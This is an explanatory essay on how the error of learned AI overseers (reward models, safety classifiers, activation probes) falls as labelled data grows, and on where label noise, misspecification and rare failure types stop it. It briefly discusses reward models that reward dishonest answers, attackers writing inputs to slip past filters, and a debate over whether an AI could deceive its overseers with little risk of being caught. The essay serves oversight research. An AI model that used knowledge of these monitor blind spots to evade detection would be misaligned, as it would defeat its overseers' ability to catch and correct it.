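# How error in learned AI overseers falls with labelled data, and where label noise stops it

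## Learned overseers, their labels and three sources of error

A learned overseer is a model trained on labelled examples to judge the behaviour of another AI system. Developers rely on them because people cannot read everything a deployed language model receives and writes, or score every response it produces during training. The common kinds are the reward model, which gives a response a numerical score; the safety classifier, which sorts text into safe and unsafe; and the probe, a small classifier whose input is a language model's internal activations (the numbers the language model computes while producing its output). Any overseer that reads a system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the bad ones is also a monitor, so the categories overlap.

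Learned overseers all get their standard of good and bad from labels, each of which is one recorded judgement about one example. An overseer's learning curve plots its error against the number of training labels. Such curves usually fall as a power of the number of labels, and many flatten out above zero, at an error floor. The height of the floor depends a good deal on what the labels are and who gives them.

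### Three overseers and their labels

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained reward models for a chat assistant. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters. At each turn the interface offered two responses, and the worker chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Each choice between two responses is a comparison, which counts as one label. The reward model uses the conversation to score a candidate response, and that score is the reward when the assistant is trained with reinforcement learning.

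Most of the experiments used about 140,000 comparisons, 96,000 of them for helpfulness. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. When the researchers labelled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

A safety classifier usually has a simpler label. In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to mark a prompt and a response each as safe or unsafe. At least three of twelve annotators judged each conversation, and the majority vote became the label. Agreement between annotators was about 74%. But a conversation can be unsafe because of the user's request even if the model declined it, in which case the response should be labelled safe. So for every conversation that the annotators had voted unsafe, three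 language models voted on whether the response itself was harmful. The researchers had chosen those models and their prompts by how well the verdicts correlated with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, so some of the new overseer's labels depend indirectly on an earlier overseer.

The main example in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) needs no annotators. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of a model's activations at one layer, at the last token (word fragment) of the text. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the sum has 3,584 weights. In one task, the probe has to tell true statements from false ones. The true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is paired with a false one that ends in "United States Marine Corps" instead. The labels come from Wikidata5M, a large collection of facts. A label can still be wrong if the swapped answer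 is also true but missing from the database.

### What a learner can choose from

Training picks one decision rule from a set of candidates, which learning theorists call the concept class. For the linear probe, the class contains every rule that multiplies each of the 3,584 activations by its own weight, adds the products, and flags the text if the sum is positive, so training the probe means choosing the weights.

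The standard measure of a class's richness is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. For example, a monitor might give each transcript a single suspicion score and flag everything above a cut-off. With one transcript, a low cut-off flags it and a high one passes it, so both labellings are possible. With two transcripts, no cut-off can flag the lower-scoring one and pass the higher-scoring one. This class, called thresholds on a line, therefore has a VC dimension of 1.

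The same reasoning works for the linear probe. If 3,584 texts each activate a different single coordinate, setting each weight to +1 or −1 can produce any pattern of flags, so the VC dimension is at least 3,584. It can't be higher, because among any 3,585 activation vectors with 3,584 coordinates, at least one is a weighted sum of the others, and its score is the same weighted sum of their scores. If the others are labelled so that every term in this sum is positive, no weights that fit those labels can make the remaining score negative. So d is exactly 3,584, or 3,585 with an adjustable cut-off. The VC dimension equals the number of weights here, but this isn't true of every rule. For example, the rule "flag x if sin(θx) is positive" has one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

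The quantity d matters because it sets the scale for how many labels a learner needs. Balcan and Haghtalab (2020) explain in *Noise in Classification* that when the labels are far fewer than d, two rules can agree on every training example and still differ widely on new ones. The learner then cannot tell from the data which rule is better.

How quickly more labels help depends on whether the class contains a perfect rule. Write err(f) for the probability that rule f disagrees with the label on a new example, and opt for the lowest value of err(f) in the class. Learning is realizable if opt = 0, so that some rule in the class makes no errors on the labels, and agnostic if the learner assumes no such thing. The excess error of a rule is

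err(f) − opt,

the amount by which it falls short of the best rule available. The distinction has practical weight, because the worst-case guarantee for excess error shrinks roughly as 1/n with n labels in the realizable setting and only as 1/√n in the agnostic one.

Balcan and Haghtalab, whose running example is a filter for social media posts, give several ways realizability can fail. The labeller may make mistakes, or the correct decision may not be a linear rule. An acceptable post and an unacceptable one may also have the same features, so no rule on those features can classify both correctly. Reward models and safety classifiers belong in the agnostic setting, since no rule can match both labels when two people label the same example differently.

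### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records which response won, so a reward model needs some assumption that links choices to scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses a and b, it puts the probability that a labeller prefers a at

P(a preferred to b | x) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

and r is the reward score. In other words, the log odds of the choice equal the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean an even split. A lead of 1 means that labellers choose the higher-scored response 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Only differences matter: adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

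Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to minimising the logistic loss over n comparisons:

L(r) = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the response the labeller chose leads by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the sum. If it trails by 2, the pair adds 2.13, and training narrows the gap.

Under this model, some disagreement among labellers is expected and is not a defect. When the true gap is 1, the formula predicts that labellers will choose the weaker response 27% of the time, and with enough comparisons the frequencies still reveal the gap. Bai and colleagues checked how well their reward models' scores predicted crowdworkers' choices on held-out pairs. The match was very close for a model trained only on helpfulness data, but the scores were slightly under-confident for one also trained on harmfulness data. These results show that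 the scores predicted crowdworkers' choices well, but not whether those choices were right.

A single score per response may not capture what people prefer. In *Lecture 8* of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert points out that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. On complex matters they can also be circular, with a preferred to b, b to c, and c to a, which no assignment of scores can reproduce. Practitioners mostly fit the model anyway, after reducing graded judgements to "chosen" and "rejected". Bai and colleagues discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

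### Three sources of error

An overseer's error against its labels splits exactly into three terms:

err(trained rule) = label noise + misspecification + estimation error.

Label noise is the error that the best possible rule, from any class, would still make on these labels. If a fraction η of the labels are wrong, and the mistakes are random and in the minority, then a rule that always gives the correct answer still disagrees with the labels at the rate η, the label-noise rate. This rate varies a lot between datasets. Wu and Wei suspect that, of the six datasets they built, the one on policy violations has the noisiest labels, because its labels mix human votes, listed categories and language-model verdicts.

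Misspecification is a mismatch between what the learner assumes and what is true. In the sum above, it is the gap between the best conceivable rule and the best rule in the class, as when a linear probe is used on texts that no linear rule can separate. The term also covers wrong assumptions about how labels arise, which can be harder to see. In an example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026), labellers may split evenly over two responses because the responses are about equally good, or because one is much worse in a way that takes effort to notice. A Bradley-Terry fit gives a small reward gap in both cases, although an overseer is most needed in the second.

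Estimation error is the trained rule's error minus the error of the best rule in the class. It comes from having finitely many labels.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the best linear probe disagrees with 8% of the labels, and the probe the developer trains disagrees with 11%. Noise then accounts for 5 points, misspecification for 3 and estimation error for 3. Ten times as many labels from the same annotators would reduce only the estimation error, so disagreement would not fall below 8%.

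Of the three, only estimation error is sure to shrink as labels of the same kind accumulate. In a class with finite VC dimension, the observed error of every rule converges on its real error as n grows, so the rule with the fewest training mistakes ends up close to the best in the class. This guarantee assumes that new examples come from the same source as the training examples, and that the learner can find the rule with the fewest mistakes. The second assumption may not hold. Balcan and Haghtalab recount a result that, under adversarial noise, finding a linear rule that clearly beats guessing is NP-hard in the worst case, even when a nearly perfect linear rule exists.

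Noise and misspecification have other remedies. Using more annotators per example can lower η, and a richer class can contain a better rule. But a richer class has a larger d, which raises estimation error for a given number of labels. More labels can offset that increase, so they can help indirectly by letting the developer use a richer class. The error floor therefore depends on the class and the kind of label.

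### Error against the labels and error against the truth

So far, error has meant disagreement with the labels, because labels are what a developer has. But the error that matters in oversight is disagreement with the truth, meaning the judgement the developer would want from someone who had taken in all the relevant evidence. The two errors can differ greatly. For example, annotators might mislabel two of ten responses, passing number 4, which is unsafe, and flagging number 9, which is safe.

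| Response | Truth | Label | Overseer A | Overseer B | Overseer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 3 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 4 | unsafe | safe (wrong) | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 6 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 7 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
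| 8 | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |
| 9 | safe | unsafe (wrong) | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 10 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| Error against the labels | | | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Error against the truth | | | 20% | 0% | 20% |

A developer who sees only the label column would pick overseer A, which has a perfect score there but misses an unsafe response. The developer could not tell overseer B, which makes no errors, from overseer C, which misses two of the four unsafe responses.

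The arithmetic behind the table applies generally. If the labels have noise rate η and an overseer's error against them is e, its error against the truth lies between |η − e| and η + e. With η = 20%, a measured error of 2% puts the true error between 18% and 22%. A very low measured error on noisy test labels is therefore a bad sign, because it means the overseer has reproduced the annotators' mistakes.

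Real overseers resemble both A and B. The crowdworkers in the Anthropic study did little fact-checking and often preferred responses with web links that did not work. A reward model that scores such responses highly matches the labels but rewards dishonesty. However, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from the crowdworkers' choices. Training may have averaged out some of their random errors, but with only 320 pairs the difference could also be chance.

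Some failures are hard to trace to a single source of error. Bai and colleagues show two answers to a question about US presidential elections, one that admits ignorance and one that is fluent but gets the number of electors wrong. Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent answer. This may have happened because workers rewarded polish, or because a person had written the fluent answer while the training data held only text from models. The researchers lean towards the second explanation.

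The size of the gap between labels and truth depends on which examples are checked. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) measured it on prompts where it should be large. They took prompts from WildGuardMix, a public dataset for training safety classifiers, and selected those to which an ensemble of classifiers gave a probability of harm between 0.35 and 0.65. People then labelled these prompts afresh. The new labels matched the original ones on 72% of the prompts, and the mismatches clustered among adversarial prompts. A classifier that reproduced the original labels perfectly would therefore be wrong on 28% of these prompts, judged by the new labels. This figure applies to the hard cases and is weak evidence about the dataset as a whole.

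The new labels can also be wrong. On prompts that two annotators labelled, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers generally use a stand-in for the true labels. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), for example, has three trained experts label each response independently and treats their majority vote as the gold standard. This removes many individual mistakes, but not those that most of the experts share.

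### The question in dispute

If a developer multiplies its annotation budget by ten or a hundred, how much does the overseer's failure rate fall, and does it eventually stop falling?

One answer, based on the worst-case theorems, is that each further gain in reliability requires many times more labels than the previous one. A more hopeful answer is that oversight tasks are seldom worst cases, so error can fall much faster in practice than those theorems guarantee. A third is that random labelling errors slow learning, but an overseer with enough labels can still approach the truth. The fourth, for which Xing supplies part of the mathematics, is that systematic errors in judgement set the lasting limit, because annotators who keep missing the same thing will repeat the mistake in any further labels.

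## The view that each further gain in reliability costs many times more labels

An overseer that errs once in a thousand examples and one that errs once in ten thousand will both usually make no mistakes on a set of a hundred. A learner needs far more than a hundred examples to tell the two apart, and more again for each further step in reliability. The worst-case theorems quantify this increase.

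### When some rule makes no errors

Take a concept class H with a finite number of rules, |H|, one of which matches every label. The learner keeps any rule that makes no mistakes on the n training examples, so the danger is that a bad rule survives by luck. A rule with error above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and it gets all n right with probability at most

(1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn).

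The chance that at least one bad rule survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances (the "union bound"), which is at most |H|e^(−εn). A developer who can tolerate a probability δ of ending up with a bad rule sets this equal to δ and solves for ε:

ε = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n.

Suppose the class has a million rules and the developer wants 99% confidence. The numerator is then about 18.4, so an error below 1% takes about 1,840 labels and an error below 0.1% takes about 18,400. Extra confidence takes far fewer additional labels than extra accuracy. With ε kept at 1%, cutting the risk of a bad rule from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of labels needed from about 1,840 to about 2,760.

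A linear probe has infinitely many rules to choose from, so ln|H| is no use. But many of those rules label the n training examples identically. A class with VC dimension d can label them in at most (en/d)^d different ways, and the logarithm of that number can replace ln|H|. The resulting error is about (d/n) log(n/d) for any learner that picks a rule with no training mistakes. The log(n/d) factor remained for decades, until a 2016 algorithm removed it by taking a majority vote over rules trained on carefully chosen subsamples, which left an error of order d/n. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) recounts this history.

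No algorithm can beat d/n on every task. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989), in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved that for any learner there is some task on which it needs at least on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. A simple construction shows where the d comes from. Pick d examples that the class can label in every possible way. Give d − 1 of them a probability of 1/n each, and put all the remaining probability on the last one. Each rare example then has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of never appearing in training. If it doesn't appear, the learner can only guess its label, because the class allows both, and half of such guesses fail. The expected error is therefore about

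(d − 1) × (1/n) × (1/e) × (1/2) = (d − 1) / (2en).

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) quote a bound of this form from earlier work. With d = 1,000 and 100,000 labels, the bound is 0.18%. For an overseer, the rare examples might be 999 unusual kinds of request, where knowing the right verdict on one doesn't help with the others.

The construction uses a different task for each n, because the rare examples always have probability 1/n. It therefore bounds the error on the worst task at each sample size, but error on any one fixed task could still fall faster.

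### When every rule makes some errors

In the realizable setting, the learner can eliminate a rule after a single mistake. In the agnostic setting, even the best rule makes mistakes, so the learner has to compare how many each rule makes, and it needs many labels to tell apart two rules with nearly equal error rates.

Suppose two rules differ only in how they treat one kind of borderline response, and annotators call that response unsafe 51% of the time. The rule that flags it agrees with the labels slightly more often. To detect this, the learner has to tell 51% from 50%. Over n independent labels of such responses, the share marked unsafe has a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). With 1,000 labels, that is 1.6 percentage points, more than the 1-point margin over 50%, and the majority label is "safe" about a quarter of the time. With 10,000 labels, the standard deviation is half a point,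 and the majority label is "safe" only about 2% of the time. If the margin were a tenth as large, the same confidence would take a million labels. In general, detecting a margin of ε takes about 1/ε² labels.

With a class of VC dimension d, the learner can face d such coins and has to work out which way each one leans separately, with only n/d flips for each. It misses leans smaller than about √(d/n), and the worst-case excess error is of the same order. Balcan and Haghtalab put the number of labels needed at about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² and call this nearly tight. That is about 1/ε times the number needed in the realizable case.

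The exponent also depends on what a developer measures. After n flips, an estimate of the coin's probability of heads is off by about 1/√n. But logarithmic loss is roughly quadratic near its minimum, so the excess loss falls as 1/n. *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) makes this point about any loss with that shape. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons can therefore look almost flat while the model still gets many close comparisons wrong.

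### The price of a tenfold cut

If excess error falls as n^(−α), a tenfold cut takes 10^(1/α) times as many labels.

| Excess error falls as | Labels to halve it | Labels to cut it tenfold | Effect of ten times the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n | 2 times | 10 times | 90% lower |
| 1/√n | 4 times | 100 times | 68% lower |
| n^(−0.25) | 16 times | 10,000 times | 44% lower |
| n^(−0.1) | 1,024 times | 10 billion times | 21% lower |

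For a class with d = 1,000 and a target of 0.1%, ignoring constants, the 1/n rate (the realizable case) requires d/ε = 1 million labels, and the 1/√n rate (the agnostic case) requires d/ε² = 1 billion. Bai and colleagues mostly had about 140,000. Constants can change these figures several-fold (the lower bound above gives about 184,000 labels for the realizable case), but that is too little to close a thousandfold gap. The gap widens as the target gets stricter. At a target of 10%, the agnostic case requires only ten times as many labels as the realizable case.

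These label requirements are for reducing excess error, and total error falls by a much smaller proportion. At the 1/√n rate, a hundred times the labels would reduce the earlier hypothetical probe's disagreement only from 11% to 8.3%, because just 3 of the 11 points were estimation error.

The theorems may be of limited use for large overseers. A safety classifier fine-tuned from a language model may have 8 billion adjustable weights. If d is close to that number, d/n is far above 1 for any realistic number of labels, and the guarantee is empty. The classifier may still learn well. Balcan and Haghtalab remark that everyday applications rarely resemble the worst agnostic cases. So if large overseers improve slowly, the VC bounds alone don't explain why.

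### Long tails of rare failures

Hutter set out to explain why the error of large neural networks, as measured by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, often falls as a power of n with an exponent well below 1/2. The error of a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters does not fall this way once the model has more data than parameters. He conjectured that the slow decline occurs because the data has unbounded complexity, so there is always something left to learn, and he built the simplest model of this that he could.

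In Hutter's model every example belongs to one of infinitely many types, and the type determines the correct label. The learner only memorises. If it met the type in training, it recalls the label, and if not, it errs. No label is ever wrong. If type i turns up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n training examples is

error(n) = Σ θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n,

because an error requires type i to be absent from all n training examples and then to turn up next.

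Everything now depends on how fast the θ_i shrink. Many kinds of data roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the ith most common item has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)) for some positive a. After n examples, the learner has met most types with a frequency well above 1/n and few with a frequency well below it. The boundary lies near rank n^(1/(1+a)). The types beyond rank k have a combined frequency of about k^(−a), up to a constant, so the unseen share is about

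n^(−a/(1+a)).

Suppose a monitor has to recognise many types of failure. The most common type accounts for 1/2 of all failures, the next for 1/6, then 1/12, with the ith type having a share of 1/(i(i+1)). These shares fall roughly as i^(−2), so a = 1 and the unseen share falls as 1/√n. With 10,000 labelled failures, the boundary between seen and unseen types is near the hundredth type, whose share is about one in 10,000. The types beyond it make up 1/101 of failures, or about 1%. Hutter's more exact formula, 0.886/√n, gives an unseen share of 0.9% with 10,000 labelled failures and 0.09% with a million. Cutting the unseen share tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many labels, the same as in the agnostic setting, although here every label is correct.

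The unseen share is much larger when the tail is heavier. With a = 0.1, the same theory gives a share of about 51% after 10,000 labelled failures and 34% after a million. Here n counts labelled failures, so if one transcript in a hundred contains a failure, a developer who samples transcripts at random has to label about 100n of them.

Other distributions give different curves. If there were only 1,000 failure types, all equally common, the unseen share would fall as e^(−n/1,000), and 10,000 labelled failures would bring it below 0.005%. If the shares shrank exponentially with rank, the error would fall as 1/n. Hutter also tried real word frequencies, from the first 20,469 words of a book. A power law fitted the learning curve reasonably well at first, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fitted line, because progress is slow only while new types keep appearing, and a text contains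 finitely many words.

New kinds of input may well keep arriving for overseers. Balcan and Haghtalab note that people write many inappropriate social media posts to get past the deployed filter, and attackers presumably do the same with a safety classifier. That would also break one of Hutter's assumptions, because the frequencies would change in response to the overseer.

A more basic weakness is that the learner in this model doesn't generalise. Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the observed curves. An overseer that has seen one role-play trick may recognise its variants, in which case many types count as one. The gain from generalising can be abrupt when data have a shared structure. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes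 a model in which hidden nested rules generate the data and a learner improves by inferring them. Its learning curve is S-shaped, with error staying high until the training set reaches a critical size and then dropping. I know of no measurement that would show which model fits AI failures better.

### Close calls between two responses

A reward model's typical mistake is to rank two responses in the wrong order. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the fact that this can happen only if the estimated gap between the two scores is off by at least the true gap, which they call the margin. If the true gap is 2 and the model estimates 0.5, the estimate is off by 1.5 but the order is right. If the true gap is 0.2, an error of 0.3 can reverse the order.

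The size of the estimation error depends on the number of comparisons and on which responses the annotators compared. Suppose they only ever compared short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones. Adding 10 to the score of every long answer would change none of the predicted choices, so no quantity of these comparisons could show whether a long answer beats a short one. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity, λ. For any two score functions f and g in the class, they compute

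(average squared difference between f's gaps and g's gaps on the compared pairs) / (variance of f − g over the test responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts),

and λ is the smallest value this ratio takes. In the example it is zero, if the class contains both versions of the scores.

Their main theorem assumes that the true score function is in the class and that scores are bounded. With high probability, the average squared error of the estimated gaps is then at most a constant times C(n)/λ, where C(n) combines the richness of the class with a term that shrinks as 1/√n. For many standard classes the richness term shrinks at that rate too. To get from there to wrong orderings, choose any cut-off k. Pairs with a true gap below k may all be wrong. A pair with a larger gap is wrong only if its estimate is off by at least k, and the share of such pairs is at most the average squared error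 divided by k². So, for some constant D,

share of wrong orderings ≤ P(true gap < k) + D × C(n) / (k²λ).

If no gap is smaller than k, the first term vanishes and the bound falls as 1/√n, so a tenfold cut again takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Halving the smallest gap quadruples the bound, which takes 16 times as many comparisons to offset. Halving the connectivity takes 4 times as many to offset. If gaps can be arbitrarily close to zero and the share of pairs with a gap below k is proportional to k, the best choice of k gives a bound that falls only as n^(−1/6), so a tenfold cut takes a million times as many comparisons. These are upper limits on the error, and the actual error may fall much faster.

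Some of the experiments do show slow progress. On synthetic data with known target scores, Pukdee and colleagues increased the number of comparisons 1,024-fold, from 128 to 131,072, and the root-mean-square error of the learned scores fell from 0.24 to 0.10. In another test they spaced the target scores evenly without changing their order, which widened the smallest gaps. This raised accuracy substantially when there were few comparisons and by less as the number grew, as the theory predicts.

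They also trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset, using new labels from a separate reward model.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (from Bai and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety comparisons) | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
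| SHP (preferences from Reddit) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of labels, accuracy varied by 8 points across the four datasets. SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that its comparisons covered the test responses better. But PKU-SafeRLHF scored slightly higher than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity, and the datasets also differ in subject matter, so the results can't isolate the effect of connectivity. They suggest that a developer can sometimes improve accuracy more by choosing different comparisons than by buying more of the same kind.

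A common recipe for collecting preference data draws N responses to a prompt and pairs the best one with one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar show that a larger N widens the margins but lowers connectivity, because the chosen responses are concentrated near the top and the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are cheap and plentiful.

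### Why voting helps an algorithm more than an overseer

Other fields of engineering reach very low failure rates without needing many times more resources for each gain. A commenter made this contrast in an online discussion of Karnofsky's *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023), using randomised algorithms as the example. If an algorithm gives the right answer to any input with probability 2/3, and we take the majority answer from k runs with fresh randomness, a standard bound shows that the probability of error is at most e^(−k/18). So 125 runs bring it below 0.1%, and each further tenfold cut takes about 42 more runs. Error-correcting codes work in a similar way. For neural networks, the commenter pointed out, k times the computation has only cut error to about k^(−α) of its former value, with α below 1, so each tenfold cut multiplies the computation needed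 instead of adding a fixed amount.

The commenter was writing about compute, not labels. Hutter explains that if model size and batch size are fixed and training uses each example once, compute is proportional to data, so the curve of error against compute is a rescaled copy of the curve of error against data. But an overseer's developer can use more compute without adding labels, by training a larger model or by letting the model reason for longer before each verdict. Measured exponents for compute therefore don't carry over to labels. The argument about labels has to rest on the theorems and on measured curves of error against the number of labels.

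The theorems contain the same contrast. The number of labels required depends on δ, the probability of an unlucky training set, only through ln(1/δ), so δ falls exponentially as labels are added, much like the error of a majority vote. The requirement grows much faster with the overseer's failure rate ε, as 1/ε or 1/ε². Adding labels therefore quickly makes a developer confident of getting an overseer with a 1% failure rate, but lowering that rate to 0.1% takes roughly 10 or 100 times as many labels.

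Voting among overseers doesn't remove the difficulty, because it reduces error exponentially only when their errors on the same input are independent. A deterministic classifier gives the same verdict every time, so repeating its vote doesn't help. Several classifiers trained on the same labels differ somewhat, but in Hutter's model they would all miss every failure type absent from those labels. Repeated votes on a label can still cancel an annotator's random slips.

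In the original dispute, the commenter thought that slow progress on reliability would make it hard for an AI system to deceive people with almost no risk of being caught. Karnofsky replied that people are also quite unreliable, but achieve high reliability when it matters by putting in more effort, consulting one another and setting up procedures to catch errors. He argued that AI systems might do the same by judging how sure they are and working harder on cases that are both uncertain and important. The commenter agreed that effort would come to vary with the stakes, but knew of no method in which the effort needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability required.

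Karnofsky's point applies to overseers as well as to the systems they watch. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of failures, a second check misses 10%, and the second check is run on everything the monitor passes. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of failures get past both, a tenfold improvement with no extra labels for the monitor. If the second check tends to miss the same failures as the monitor, the figure stays close to 1%. The large increase in labels needed for each tenfold cut in error applies to a single trained rule, and a developer can avoid part of it to the extent that other checks fail on different cases.

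## The view that real learning curves can fall faster than the worst-case rates

The d/n lower bound uses a different task at each sample size, and the rare kinds of request in these tasks become rarer as the number of labels grows. Real requests usually come from one source, and their frequencies don't depend on how many the developer labels.

Suppose there are 999 rare kinds, each with a fixed probability of 1 in 100,000. The chance that n labels miss a given kind is about e^(−n/100,000), and a learner that guesses on the missed kinds has an expected error of

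999 × (1/100,000) × e^(−n/100,000) × (1/2).

| Labels | Error on the fixed task | Error on a task rebuilt for each n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.49% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 0.45% | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00002% | 0.018% |

On the fixed task, error barely changes at first, equals the worst-case figure at 100,000 labels, and then drops sharply. The last tenfold increase in labels reduces error about 8,000-fold, compared with tenfold under the worst-case rate.

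*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) objects that the classical theorems bound only the worst error at each sample size across all possible data distributions. A developer who trains on increasingly large samples from one source sees a single learning curve, which may lie far below that worst case. The paper cites experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than the worst-case theory suggests.

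### Rates that hold for each distribution separately

Bousquet and colleagues keep the demand that a guarantee cover every distribution, but let its constants vary. A concept class is universally learnable at rate R if some algorithm satisfies, for every realizable distribution P,

expected error after n labels ≤ C × R(cn) for all n,

where C and c may depend on P. In the classical theory, one pair of constants has to serve all distributions at once.

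With this change, the best universal rate of any nontrivial class is e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow. For example, the curve for a single distribution can fall as 1/n², but no class has 1/n² as its best rate.

Any finite class of rules achieves the exponential rate. If ε is the smallest nonzero error of any rule in the class, the chance that some faulty rule fits all n labels is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. This is the union bound from the worst-case argument, but ε is now fixed by the task instead of being a target that the developer keeps lowering.

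For thresholds on a line, the best universal rate is 1/n, the same as in the worst case. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every transcript above an unknown cut-off is unsafe. After n labels, the nearest labelled score on each side of the cut-off is about 1/n away on average. If the learner places its own cut-off midway between those two scores, it will be off by about 1/(2n) on average, and will misjudge that share of transcripts. Doubling the number of labels therefore halves the error, however many labels the developer already has.

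The third possibility arises when the class contains every rule. A learner can still approach zero error on every distribution, but for any rate, however slow, there is some distribution on which its error falls more slowly. Hutter's memorising learner is an example, because it has infinitely many types to learn and learning one type's label does not help it predict the others. Its learning curve is a power law whose exponent gets closer to zero as the tail of rare types gets heavier, so slow power laws are compatible with the universal theory.

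### Which rate applies to a linear probe

Whether a class contains certain infinite trees determines its learning rate. One such tree, the Littlestone tree, is a branching series of questions, each asking for the label of an example. Each of the two possible answers leads to a question about another example. A class contains the tree only if every finite sequence of answers along a branch agrees with some rule in the class.

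Thresholds on the real line have an infinite Littlestone tree. The first question can be about the score 0.5, and the next about 0.25 if the answer is "unsafe" or 0.75 if it is "safe". Whatever the answers so far, an interval of possible cut-offs remains, so the questions can go on forever. If scores are positive whole numbers, no such tree exists. After an answer of "unsafe" for a score of 1,000, for example, at most 1,000 cut-offs remain, so the questions on that branch run out. Whole-number thresholds therefore get the exponential rate, though they have the same VC dimension as thresholds on the real line, which is 1.

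An infinite Littlestone tree rules out exponential learning rates by an argument similar to the classical lower bound. Suppose the data come from a random path down the tree, and the example at depth k has probability 2^(−k). After n labels, the learner has probably seen few examples deeper than about log₂ n. The next example on the path has probability about 1/n, and the learner can only guess its label. Unlike in the classical bound, the distribution stays fixed as n grows, because at every n the path still has an unseen example with probability of about 1/n.

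The second structure is the VCL tree, named after Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone. Each node at the first level contains one example, each node at the second contains two, and so on, with a branch for every combination of labels. A class with an infinite VCL tree can label arbitrarily large sets in every possible way, so a class with finite VC dimension cannot have one.

A linear probe with 3,584 weights has a VC dimension of about 3,584, so it has no infinite VCL tree. It does have an infinite Littlestone tree, because a linear rule can act as a threshold along a line in activation space. Its best universal rate in the realizable setting is therefore 1/n, so exponential learning is not guaranteed for linear probes in general.

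### When no rule is perfect

Realizability is a poor assumption for most overseers because annotators disagree. In *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, Hanneke and Moran (2026) dropped this assumption and found that the same trees still sort hypothesis classes by how fast their error can fall, but that the rates for excess error are different from those in the realizable case.

| Concept class | Infinite Littlestone tree | Infinite VCL tree | Realizable rate | Agnostic rate |
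|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any finite class | no | no | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds on whole numbers | no | no | e^(−n) | e^(−o(n)) |
| Thresholds on the real line, linear probes | yes | no | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| All labellings of infinitely many types | yes | yes | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

The exponential rate for finite classes holds even when annotators are almost evenly split, because the split stays the same as labels arrive. If annotators call a kind of response unsafe 51% of the time, the majority of 10,000 labels of that kind is wrong about 2% of the time, and the majority of 40,000 is wrong about once in 30,000. The worst-case rate of 1/√n depends on a task where the split gets closer to even as the developer collects more labels.

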